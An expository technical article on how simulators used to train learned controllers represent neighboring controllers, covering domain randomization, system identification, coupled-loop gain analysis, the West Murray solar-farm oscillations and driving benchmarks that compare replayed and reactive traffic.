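# How training simulators represent neighboring controllers: domain randomization, system identification and simulator fidelity

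## How controllers are trained in simulation, and where other controllers enter

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a system and chooses actions that affect it. A cruise control reads speed and distance and sets the throttle. A voltage regulator reads the voltage on a power line and moves a transformer tap. Engineers traditionally write the rule that maps measurements to actions by hand. A learned controller gets its rule from training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Most of this training takes place in a simulator, and engineers then deploy the trained controller on the real system.

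The system a learned controller acts on usually contains other controllers. A car shares the road with human drivers and other manufacturers' cruise controls, a voltage regulator shares its line with solar inverters that also adjust the voltage, and a trading program shares a market with other trading programs. A *neighbor* is another controller, automated or human, whose actions affect the same physical system or shared resource. A *neighbor model* is the part of a simulator that determines what a neighbor does. Much of what a learned controller can do after deployment depends on the neighbor model, but developers have usually given it less attention than the physics.

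Simulation is attractive mainly because learning by trial and error takes so many trials. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, write that it usually takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples. Collecting these on a physical machine could take thousands of hours, with random exploration putting the hardware at risk throughout. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used about 100 million samples to train a robot arm to push a puck across a table. Their cluster of 100 processor cores simulated these in eight hours. At the nominal 0.04 seconds per step, a real arm would have needed at least 46 days of uninterrupted pushing. Simulators can also repeat a scenario exactly, which is not possible on a real road or power line.

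### Policies, rewards and the sim-to-real gap

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that scores the step. A *policy* π is a mapping from states to actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

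$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

For a cruise control, the state might include the speeds and gaps of nearby cars, the action might be an acceleration, and the reward might be a small penalty for hard braking and a very large one for a collision. The framework assumes that the transition function does not change over time.

A simulator's transition function only approximates the real one. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the difference between the two environments from the difference in one policy's return across them, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. The *sim-to-real gap* here means the second, the performance lost when a policy moves to the real system. A simulator can be wrong in ways that never affect the task, and Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact replica is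 neither achievable nor necessary. But even a small error can do great damage, because training favors whatever behavior earns reward, including behavior that exploits the simulator's mistakes. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) describe agents in a 2020 experiment that learned to exploit the physics engine for an advantage.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap differently, as how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real system. A controller that performs equally badly in simulation and on the real system has no gap by the first definition and a large one by the second.

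### Three remedies for an inaccurate simulator

*Domain randomization* trains one policy over many simulators. The designer picks the uncertain parameters ξ, such as masses, friction and delays, and a probability distribution p(ξ) over them. At the start of each training episode the program draws a value of ξ, usually holds it fixed until the episode ends, and updates the policy on the result. The objective becomes

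$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big],$$

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights and J(θ, ξ) is the expected return in the simulator with parameters ξ. The hope is that the real system resembles one of the draws.

Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters in this way. They let the mass of each arm segment range from a quarter to four times its default and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times. They also varied the puck's friction, the table's height, the time between actions and the sensor noise. A policy trained without randomization succeeded in none of 10 trials on the real arm. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory, also trained with randomization, succeeded in 89% of 28. The benefit of randomization is hard to dispute. The evidence for the added benefit of memory rests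 on rather few trials, although theory would predict it.

*System identification* attacks the error from the other side, by estimating a model of the system from measured inputs and outputs. An engineer runs experiments on the real machine, records actions and resulting states, and chooses the parameters whose predictions fit best, typically by least squares:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \big\| s_{t+1} - f_{\xi}(s_t, a_t) \big\|^2,$$

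where $f_\xi$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. Early roboticists could do this by linear regression, Muratore and colleagues explain, because the equations of rigid-body motion are linear in certain combinations of masses, lengths and moments of inertia. The method can only tune what the model contains. Tobin and colleagues call it time-consuming and error-prone, and they list effects such as gear backlash and wear that the physics simulators of the time left out altogether. *Phys2Real* (2025) adds that identification often yields a static model, which cannot follow conditions that vary after deployment. Practitioners commonly combine it with randomization: they calibrate the simulator first and then randomize it, so that the range has a good chance of covering the real system.

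The third remedy changes the controller instead of the simulator. A *residual policy* leaves an existing controller in place and adds a learned correction to its output:

$$a_t = a_{\text{base}}(s_t) + \pi_\theta(s_t).$$

The existing rule handles most of the control, and training only has to correct its errors. (Roboticists also use residual models, which correct a simulator's predictions rather than the controller.) *Online adaptation* infers current conditions during operation. In a 2017 design by Yu and co-workers, one module estimates the simulator's parameters from recent states and actions, and the policy takes that estimate as an additional input. Peng and colleagues objected that this requires choosing in advance which parameters to estimate. They instead gave past states and actions to a network with memory, which learned during training to keep a useful summary of them. Rapid Motor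 Adaptation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as a well-known example of adaptation, conditions the policy on a compressed code for the environment's dynamics, learned with the help of information available only in the simulator.

### Neighbors as a hidden part of the environment

Nothing so far mentions a second controller. To add some, let the learned controller choose action a while its neighbors choose actions b = (b₁, …, bₙ). The physics gives the next state with probability P(s′ | s, a, b), which depends on everyone's actions. If the neighbors choose b with probability π_N(b | s), then averaging over their choices gives

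$$P_{\text{eff}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_N(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the dynamics one agent faces, given the joint policy of all the others, "individual environment dynamics". A control engineer would call this the *effective plant*, meaning the physics plus the feedback of all neighbors.

The left side of the equation contains no b, so the learned controller faces what looks like an ordinary single-agent problem. The transition probabilities include the effects of the neighbors' policies, along with those of gravity and friction. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that as long as the other policies stay fixed, each agent has a stationary decision process to learn from, so standard algorithms run without modification.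 But training fits the policy to P_eff and therefore to one particular π_N, and the finished policy contains no record of which neighbors those were.

The state s in this equation must include any memory the neighbors have. For example, a regulator that waits thirty seconds before it acts responds to its timer as well as the present voltage, so the timer belongs in s. If the learned controller cannot measure the timer, it sees only part of the state. Neighbors that keep learning cause a different problem, because π_N changes and P_eff changes with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that a controller's expected return can then change even if the physics and its own policy stay the same.

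Now write ψ for whatever determines the neighbors' behavior, as ξ determines the physics. Conventional domain randomization maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta, \xi, \psi_0)\big],$$

with the neighbors fixed at a single setting ψ₀ that the developer may never have thought of as a choice. Drawing a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance of every simulated car, yet the driver behind still applies the same rule for when to brake. After a million such draws the policy may cope with ice and remain fitted to one kind of driver. Of the 95 quantities that Peng and colleagues varied, the nearest to a neighbor's behavior are the gains of the arm's own position controller, the low-level loop that moves each joint to the angle the policy requests. They drew these gains from half to twice their default values. The same could be done with the gains of somebody else's controller,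 but the puck-pushing task had no somebody else.

Their experiments do give an idea of how much performance can drop when one quantity is held fixed in training. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29% when they stopped varying the time between actions, and to 25% when they trained without sensor noise. Extending these results to neighbors is an analogy, since a delay is much simpler than a driver.

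A wide enough p(ξ) can sometimes partly make up for a wrong ψ₀. Many developers apply random pushes to a simulated robot, and a policy that survives them will also tolerate some jostling by a neighbor. But a neighbor's response depends on what the learned controller has just done. Random pushes are independent of it, so no amount of them can reproduce that dependence. Chen and colleagues prove that domain randomization can succeed without any real-world training data, but they assume that the real environment belongs to the set of simulated ones. If every simulator has the wrong neighbors, the real system can lie outside that set no matter how widely the designer varies friction, and the proof then doesn't cover it.

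Aljalbout and colleagues list simulated people among the sources of error in robotics for a similar reason. Simulators typically represent humans as simplified agents with predefined motion patterns and basic reactions, and a policy can learn to exploit inaccuracies in how those agents behave.

### Recordings, rules, populations and learners

Developers have specified π_N in several ways, which differ in how much the neighbor's behavior can vary and what it depends on. The simplest is *log replay*, in which each neighbor repeats a recorded trajectory, so b depends on the time but not on what the learned controller does. Such a neighbor is *static*. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, which offers log replay as one of its modes.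 The replayed cars move as the real cars did, and the scene stays close to the original as long as the tested planner drives roughly as the recorded driver did. Once the planner drives differently, the simulation soon diverges from anything that could have happened.

A neighbor controlled by a fixed rule is *reactive*, meaning that it responds to the learned controller, but always by the same formula. nuPlan's other mode uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds. The simulated cars start from recorded positions and speeds, follow the center of their lane, and slow down when the planner pulls in front of them. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that this reduces false collisions. Only vehicles follow the rule. Pedestrians and cyclists in the same simulation still follow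 the recording, because their behavior is often uncooperative and hard to model.

With a *partner population*, the simulator holds a set of different policies for the neighbor and draws from it for each episode, which amounts to domain randomization over ψ. A simulator for a voltage regulator could hold twenty inverter controllers that differ in their delay and in how steeply they respond to a voltage error, and connect a random handful to the line for each episode. Logs of a thousand different drivers are not a substitute, because the recorded drivers behave differently from one another but do not respond to the learned controller.

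The last kind of neighbor also learns, so its policy changes during training. In *self-play*, the neighbors are copies of the learning policy. For example, a trading program might practice in a simulated market where every other trader runs the program's current version. The neighbor can instead be an adversary, as in a robotics method by Pinto and co-workers, described by Aljalbout and colleagues, that trains the adversary alongside the main agent and rewards it for destabilizing that agent with well-placed disturbances. Muratore and colleagues warn that an unrestricted adversary can always create situations in which the main agent cannot win and so learns nothing, which gives the designer one more quantity to tune.

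This order runs from less to more freedom in the neighbor, which is not the same as more realism. A recorded driver is realistic until the learned controller deviates from what happened in the recording, because the recorded driver cannot react. Copies of a learning policy react to everything the controller does, but possibly in ways no human driver ever has.

### From noisy sensors to simulated partners

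Muratore and colleagues trace randomized simulation to the Monte Carlo method, published in 1949, which computes results from repeated random sampling. They credit Jakobi and co-workers with arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot, in 1995. That controller had learned with random noise added to its sensors and actuators. In 1997 Jakobi hypothesized that a controller that performs reliably under such noise will transfer however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. Early methods mostly disturbed the controller's input and output signals, while later ones changed the simulated world itself. By 2015 Mordatch and co-workers had a small humanoid robot walking on trajectories optimized across an ensemble of physics models.

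The technique spread quickly from 2017 on. Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on crude synthetic images with random textures, lights and camera positions, none of which had to look plausible. The detector located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimeters. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world would appear as one more variation. Later that year, Peng and colleagues applied the idea to dynamics. In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube using a program that set the ranges automatically, widening each parameter's limits until performance dropped too far.

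Researchers added other agents to simulators more slowly. Pinto and co-workers published a learned adversary in 2017, but its task was to produce difficult disturbances, not to resemble a real neighbor. Driving benchmarks such as nuPlan later included neighbors meant to resemble real road users. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) still divides domain randomization into visual and dynamics types, and its examples of dynamics randomization are object masses, joint frictions and contact forces, none of which involves another agent.

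Formally, the extension to neighbors only replaces p(ξ) with a joint distribution p(ξ, ψ), but choosing that distribution is difficult. An engineer can measure friction and justify a range for it because it is a number, but a neighbor's policy is a function from situations to actions, and someone has to decide which functions to sample from.

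## How a neighbor's feedback changes the system a controller acts on

The simplest choice is a linear function, which makes the neighbor's response proportional to the error it measures. Control engineers were analyzing pairs of interacting controllers by the 1960s, and their algebra gives the effective plant exactly when the system is linear.

Let controller 1 use an input u₁ to regulate a measurement y₁, while the neighbor uses u₂ to regulate y₂. Each input also affects the other controller's measurement. If all quantities are deviations from normal operation and the system has had time to settle,

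$$y_1 = g_{11}u_1 + g_{12}u_2, \qquad y_2 = g_{21}u_1 + g_{22}u_2.$$

Each g is a *gain*, the change in a measurement per unit of input. If two adjoining rooms each have a heater, g₁₂ is how much one unit of input to heater 2 warms room 1.

While the neighbor keeps its input constant, u₂ = 0 and controller 1 has a gain of g₁₁. Now suppose the neighbor has *integral action*, meaning that it goes on adjusting its input until its error is zero. Then y₂ returns to 0, which requires u₂ = −(g₂₁/g₂₂)u₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives

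$$y_1 = \left(g_{11} - \frac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{22}}\right)u_1.$$

The heaters and the wall have not changed, but heater 1 affects its own room differently because thermostat 2 responds to it.

In 1966 Bristol proposed the ratio of the two gains as a measure of interaction. Skogestad and Postlethwaite, in the second edition of their textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control*, derive this *relative gain* as

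$$\lambda = \frac{g_{11}}{g_{11} - g_{12}g_{21}/g_{22}} = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}g_{21}}{g_{11}g_{22}}}.$$

A λ of 1 means that the neighbor does not change the steady-state gain. If, for example, g₁₁ = g₂₂ = 1 and g₁₂ = g₂₁ = 0.8, the effective gain is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and λ is about 2.8. In the two rooms, heater 1 warms room 2, thermostat 2 turns its heater down, and room 1 loses some of the heat it was getting through the wall. If g₂₁ is −0.8 instead, the effective gain is 1.64 and λ is about 0.61. This could happen if heater 1 were a heat pump that drew its heat from room 2. Thermostat 2 would then turn its heater up, which would help warm room 1.

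Suppose a developer tunes controller 1 assuming its gain is 1. Each time the neighbor settles, controller 1 changes u₁ by the amount that should cancel its error. With a true gain of 0.36, each change removes only 36% of the error. With a true gain of 1.64, each change overshoots and leaves an error 64% as large with the opposite sign. In both cases, the error shrinks toward zero over repeated changes. But if g₁₂ and g₂₁ are both 1.2, the effective gain is −0.44, so each change acts in the wrong direction and makes the error 44% larger.

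A neighbor without integral action has a weaker effect, which depends on its tuning. If it applies u₂ = −k₂y₂, the effective gain becomes g₁₁ − g₁₂g₂₁k₂/(1 + g₂₂k₂). *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on coupled control loops, gives an example in which this gain is (1 − k₂)/(1 + k₂). The gain falls from 1 to 0 as k₂ rises from 0 to 1, and is negative for larger k₂. The neighbor's owner can therefore reverse the effect of controller 1 by raising k₂ alone. If controller 1 has integral action, it will then increase its own error.

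The steady-state gain alone is not enough to determine whether the combined system is stable, because the system may never reach a steady state. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give an example with four loops in which every relative gain is exactly 1 and each loop is stable by itself, yet the four together can be unstable. They argue that the relative gain matters most near the highest frequencies at which a controller is still effective, although engineers usually calculate it at steady state.

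### Two controllers on one variable

A smaller example shows the dynamics. Let x be the deviation of a voltage from its target, which two controllers both measure and both correct:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t) + d(t), \qquad u_1 = -k_1x, \quad u_2 = -k_2x.$$

Here d is a disturbance, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly each controller reacts. All the figures that follow are arithmetic from this equation and do not come from an experiment. Putting the neighbor's rule into the equation gives the effective plant of controller 1:

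$$x(t+1) = (1 - k_2)\,x(t) + u_1(t) + d(t).$$

With both rules in place and no further disturbance, each step multiplies x by 1 − k₁ − k₂. The deviation dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the combined loop is stable only if

$$0 < k_1 + k_2 < 2.$$

Suppose a developer trains controller 1 with a neighbor that does nothing, and penalizes the sum of x² over time. After a disturbance of size 1, the total penalty is 1/(1 − (1 − k₁)²), which is smallest at k₁ = 1, so the trained controller removes any disturbance in one step. A second developer trains another controller in the same way, also obtains a gain of 1, and connects it to the same line. Together the two controllers now subtract twice the deviation, so x changes sign at every step without shrinking.

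| Neighbor's gain k₂, with k₁ = 1 | Factor per step | x after a disturbance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 1 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 |

With k₂ = 1.2, the oscillation grows to about six times its original size in ten steps. A neighbor with this gain works well alone, leaving a fifth of the deviation after one step. Neither developer would have discovered the problem by adding random disturbances in training, because if the disturbances are independent from step to step and average zero, the best gain with an idle neighbor is still 1.

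For a known neighbor, the best choice is k₁ = 1 − k₂. A controller trained with a neighbor whose gain is 1 should do nothing. If k₂ = 1.2, the best k₁ is −0.2, which means pushing x slightly away from its target to offset the neighbor's overcorrection. This controller works perfectly while the neighbor is online, but if the neighbor goes offline, x grows by 20% at every step. So even a correct neighbor model can produce a fragile controller if the real neighbor sometimes disconnects. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a related danger in loops with integral action. If a loop's steady-state relative gain is negative, the whole system is unstable, that loop is unstable by itself, or the rest of the system is unstable when that loop is switched off.

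When k₂ is unknown, a developer can train over a range of values, estimate it from data or let k₁ adapt during operation.

Real voltage control has the same structure with more variables. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, model solar and battery inverters that each adjust their reactive power, the part of an inverter's output that raises or lowers voltage, according to the local voltage. Their equation is

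$$v(t+1) = (I - XK)\,v(t),$$

where v lists the voltage deviations, X records how much each inverter affects each voltage, and K holds the inverters' gains. If two inverters share one connection point and each unit of reactive power shifts the voltage by one unit, this reduces to the two-controller example. Dong and Cui point out that gains set too low regulate the voltage poorly while gains set too high demand excessive control inputs, and that operators commonly choose the gains offline and then leave them fixed.

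*Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) gives the sensitivities of voltage to reactive power for two nodes of a real network, where each inverter sets its reactive power in proportion to the voltage deviation. The four sensitivities lie between 1.55 and 1.61, so either inverter moves both voltages by nearly the same amount. The system is stable if the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the sensitivity matrix multiplied by the inverters' slopes is below 1. By that criterion, an inverter working alone could have a slope of up to about 0.64 at the first node or 0.62 at the second. If both inverters are active with equal slopes, the limit for each falls to about 0.32 because, as in the toy example, stability limits roughly the sum of their slopes.

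### Coupling, speed and number

Coupling strength depends on the size of g₁₂g₂₁ relative to g₁₁g₂₂. In the voltage example, both controllers regulate the same variable, so the two products are equal. If the neighbor holds x at zero, controller 1 has no steady-state effect. On power lines, coupling depends on where the inverters are. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) finds that solar inverters on long rural lines, especially near the far end, are more prone to instability and need their slopes set more cautiously. Giving every inverter the same slope therefore risks instability.

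The relative speed of the loops can matter as much. The unstable pair with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.2 becomes stable if controller 1 acts only at every second step. After a disturbance of 1, x goes to −1.2 when both act, then to 0.24 when the neighbor acts alone, then to −0.29 and 0.06. Skogestad and Postlethwaite show something similar for two integral controllers whose interaction multiplies the effective gain by six. With one loop five times slower than the other, the system is stable but oscillates badly. Making it about 22 times slower removes the oscillation, but control of one variable is then very slow.

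How detailed a neighbor model must be also depends on the neighbor's speed relative to the learned controller. A much slower neighbor hardly changes while the learned controller acts, so a constant or a slow drift can represent it. A much faster neighbor has already settled by the time the learned controller measures the result of its action. It still changes the gain, from g₁₁ to g₁₁ − g₁₂g₂₁/g₂₂ if it has integral action, but the details of its rule hardly matter. For nested loops, Skogestad and Postlethwaite suggest treating the loops separately only if their speeds differ by a factor of about five or more. A neighbor of similar speed is harder to model because its delays and exact gains affect the outcome. Two drivers responding to each other in traffic probably react at similar speeds.

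The number of neighbors matters because their gains add up. In the voltage example, n identical controllers of gain k are stable only if nk is below 2. With a gain of 0.5, three controllers settle, but adding a fourth makes x flip sign forever. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) similarly finds that when inverters' output is proportional to the voltage error, instability is more likely in large distribution systems, and avoiding it can require very small slopes. A training simulator with one neighbor may therefore poorly represent a line with thirty, even if it models that one neighbor perfectly.

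A low training loss does not guarantee stability either. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) compares neural-network voltage controllers trained with and without a constraint that guarantees stability. In simulation, the unconstrained controllers produced very large oscillations despite their low training loss.

### Solar farms in West Murray

*Power System Limitations in North Western Victoria* (Australian Energy Market Operator, 2019) describes five solar farms in West Murray, a remote part of the Australian grid. In simulation, the farms' voltages kept oscillating after a fault on a single line, and each farm's response worsened the responses of the others. Taking inverters offline reduced the oscillations, but lowering the farms' output while keeping every inverter connected did not. This fits the arithmetic above, since a connected inverter still contributes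 its feedback at low output.

AEMO limited the farms' output from September 2019. At the end of November it switched parts of the real network to test the prediction, and the oscillations appeared. It then allowed only half of the inverters to stay online. AEMO's *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020) reports that it provisionally removed the limits in April 2020, after successful tests of new settings for the inverters' controllers.

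A different oscillation, at 17 cycles per second, appeared in the same area in 2020. It was small, at most 2.2% of the voltage from peak to peak at the main substation. AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025), a joint investigation with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, first simulated three farms suspected of causing it, one at a time, each connected to an idealized grid with no other farms. Training a controller with static neighbors is similar. Each farm had a weakly damped resonance at that frequency in weak sunlight but became unstable only on a grid much weaker than the real one, so the single-farm tests did not explain the oscillation.

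The investigators then modeled the farms within the whole area. With the other two farms offline, the third was barely stable in weak sunlight. With both neighbors online in weak sunlight, it oscillated without dying down. With both neighbors in strong sunlight, its oscillations died down fastest. The neighbors could therefore stabilize or destabilize the third farm, depending on the sunlight. AEMO still identifies the third farm as the main cause, because the risk remained when either neighbor was absent, and new settings at that farm alone removed the resonance. Engineers designed these controllers by hand, so the case is evidence about feedback between controllers and not about reinforcement learning, but a learned controller connected to the same line would act on the same effective plant.

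### When a neighbor can be left out

Most neighbors do not cause such trouble. *Interaction* notes that a large industrial plant can have thousands of loops and that engineers can often tune them one by one because the coupling is negligible. The exceptions it lists include boilers, paper machines and distillation columns. It suggests, as a rough guide, compensating for the interaction when the relative gain is outside the range 0.67 to 1.5, a criterion that would include both of the 0.8 examples above.

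Under a stricter test, each controller must affect its own measurement more than all the others do together. If it does, and if each loop is stable alone and doesn't amplify changes in its target too much, the interaction cannot make the system unstable. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the limit on amplification as the controller's gain on its own measurement divided by the sum of the others' gains on that measurement, which is 1.25 in both 0.8 examples. Those pairs can therefore be stable even though the neighbor changes the steady-state gain by 64%. A controller tuned for the wrong gain would still perform worse than it could.

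One-way coupling, however strong, cannot destabilize loops that are stable alone. If u₁ affects y₂ but u₂ does not affect y₁, then g₁₂ is zero and no signal travels back. The coupling can still hurt performance: in one of Skogestad and Postlethwaite's examples, the first loop disturbs the second with a gain of 5, and engineers have to make the first loop about five times slower to keep the second within its limits. Coupling is also one-way when a car follows a truck whose driver ignores traffic behind. The truck's braking strongly affects the car, but nothing the car does changes the truck's braking, so a simulator can represent the truck by a recording.

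## Neighbors that do not react: recordings and fixed conditions

Log replay treats every vehicle in the scene as unable to react, including those whose drivers would have responded. To make a recording, a human drives a car fitted with sensors. Software then detects the surrounding road users in each frame, links the detections into tracks, and stores each road user's position, heading, size and speed. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues also infer the state of traffic lights from these tracks, labeling a light green if vehicles are moving through the intersection in the direction it controls. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, instead took their recordings from cameras mounted above 15 intersections in Beijing. They scored each track for completeness and compliance with traffic rules and discarded the low-scoring scenarios, so their recordings probably contain fewer rule-breakers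 than the real intersections do.

The simulator then puts the learned controller in the place of one recorded vehicle, at that vehicle's original position and speed. A nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step the controller chooses its steering and acceleration, the physics moves its car, and the simulator looks up everyone else's next position in the recording. The effective plant no longer averages over what the neighbors might do, because their action at time t is always the recorded one, $\hat b_t$:

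$$P_{\text{eff}}(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, a, \hat b_t).$$

Once the controller departs from the recorded course, $\hat b_t$ is a response to a situation that no longer exists. Suppose the recorded car traveled at a steady speed with another car 10 meters behind it. If the learned controller brakes gently, at 2 meters per second squared, it is t² meters behind its recorded position after t seconds. The following car hits it after 3.2 seconds, although an attentive driver would have slowed down.

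### Two errors from one recording

The voltage example from the previous section shows that replay can err in either direction. Suppose an old regulator with a gain of 0.2 shares the line with a neighbor whose gain is 1.2. Together they multiply the deviation by −0.4 at each step, so a disturbance of 1 fades quickly. The neighbor's inputs are −1.2, 0.48, −0.19, 0.08 and so on. A developer records these inputs and replays them while trying new gains for controller 1. The results below again come from arithmetic.

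| Gain of controller 1 | x with the replayed neighbor | x with the real neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as recorded) | 1, −0.4, 0.16, −0.06, 0.03 | 1, −0.4, 0.16, −0.06, 0.03 |
| 0 | 1, −0.2, 0.28, 0.09, 0.16 | 1, −0.2, 0.04, −0.01, 0.00 |
| 1 | 1, −1.2, 0.48, −0.19, 0.08 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07 |

With a gain of 0, the controller makes no correction, which is acceptable on the real line because the neighbor removes the deviation by itself. In replay, however, the deviation settles at 0.14, so training would penalize an acceptable action. With a gain of 1, the deviation fades in replay but grows without limit on the real line, so training would not reveal the danger.

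Adding fresh random disturbances to the replay makes the hidden danger worse. The replayed neighbor does not respond to them, so controller 1 has to correct them alone, and the best gain for doing that is 1. The more these disturbances dominate the training, the closer the gain moves to 1, but any gain above 0.8 is unstable with the real neighbor.

In traffic, the harmless action might be a merge that needs the car behind to slow slightly. A real driver would probably make room, but the replayed one drives on and the simulator counts a collision. The dangerous action might be a sharp brake that makes each following driver brake harder than the one in front, a reaction that replay leaves out. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out a related problem, that a controller can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to open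 because it opened in the recording. In real traffic, another driver might close that gap.

Driving experiments document the actions a simulator penalizes much better than the dangers it hides. Collisions with replayed cars that can't react are easy to count, but a chain of overreacting drivers can't occur in a simulator where no driver reacts.

### Planners in replayed and responsive traffic

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested several driving planners on the same 1,118 nuPlan scenes, once with replayed cars and once with IDM cars. The overall score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, safety margins, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, and an at-fault collision can reduce it to zero. Each cell below gives the result with replayed traffic, then with IDM traffic, and higher is always better.

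| Planner | Overall score | Collision avoidance | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 / 92.1 | 98.1 / 97.9 | 92.1 / 90.3 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.6 / 76.1 | 94.2 / 95.2 | 90.7 / 77.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 / 82.7 | 95.9 / 93.1 | 94.2 / 85.9 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 91.3 / 90.6 | 97.4 / 97.1 | 94.4 / 91.3 |
| Recorded human course | 93.5 / 80.3 | 98.8 / 85.6 | 99.0 / 99.0 |

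PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating human drivers in recorded scenes, and they lose between 7 and 9 points when the traffic responds. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the loss to the change from static neighbors in training to reactive ones. That is plausible, but most of the loss is in progress, and PlanTF's collision avoidance improves slightly. IDM cars regularly block the road in nuPlan, as Jaeger and colleagues also report, so some of the lost points may come from the IDM cars' odd behavior rather than the planners' overreliance on recordings.

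The bottom row shows the reverse mismatch, in which the tested car repeats the human driver's recorded course while the cars around it follow the IDM. The course was safe when the human drove it, but its collision avoidance drops by 13 points because the neighbors are no longer where they were in the recording. A real driver would have adjusted. The recorded course is therefore a sensible upper bound for planners in replayed traffic but a poor one in responsive traffic, where most of the planners in the table beat it.

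CaRL loses only 0.7 points. Its neighbors in training could explain this, since each training scene used replayed or IDM traffic with equal probability, so CaRL had already trained among IDM cars before the test. The learning method could also explain it, because CaRL learned by trial and error over 500 million simulated steps rather than by copying human drivers. Both the learning method and the neighbor model differ in this comparison, so their effects cannot be separated. A high score in both kinds of traffic also does not prove that a planner would drive well among humans, who follow neither a recording nor the IDM.

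CaRL's training gives a clear example of replay penalizing an acceptable action, standing still. Replayed cars drive into a stationary car in their path, so Jaeger and colleagues had to ignore collisions that happened while the controller's car was stopped.

This flaw is sometimes useful. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lu and co-workers whose reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road. In responsive traffic, the best policy under that reward would be to never move. They think the policy learned to drive anyway because it also imitated human drivers and because replayed cars crash into a parked one. They saw a similar effect with a version of their own reward tuned to nuPlan's score, which rewards comfort and keeping to the speed limit even when the car is stationary. In replayed traffic, the policy learned not to stand still, helped by the risk of being hit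 and by starting each scene at the human driver's speed. The same reward produced worse driving in CARLA, a simulator with reactive traffic. A developer who tuned a reward only in replay could easily miss that it depended on neighbors that never brake.

### Changing only the neighbors

Yadav and Meisen isolated the effect of the neighbor model better by training the same driving model with different neighbors. A neural network controls their reactive neighbors, taking the tested car's state into account and steering each neighbor toward a position from its own recording. One version trained with replayed neighbors, another with reactive ones, and a third with a random half of each. All three then drove six-second scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded urban driving, while replanning at different intervals. The table gives the percentage of collisions.

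| Time between plans | Replayed | Reactive | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| 3 s | 2.59 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| 2 s | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| 1.5 s | 2.31 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| 1 s | 2.24 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 s | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.10 |

The mixture gave the fewest collisions at four of the six intervals. Reactive neighbors led to fewer collisions than replayed ones at every interval except the shortest, half a second, where replay did better. These differences are small. At one second, for example, replay and reactive training differ by 0.14 points, and each result varied by about 0.15 between runs. The spreads also overlap at half a second.

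Reactive training had its largest advantage early in each scene. In the first second, it reduced collisions by more than 23% at every replanning interval, but the five longer intervals count as one result because the car has not yet replanned within that second. In the last two seconds, replay-trained models did better, especially with the fastest replanning. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their reactive neighbors drift or become passive over several seconds, while recorded drivers stay as assertive as they really were. If so, the late disadvantage comes from their particular neighbor model, and better reactive neighbors would remove it.

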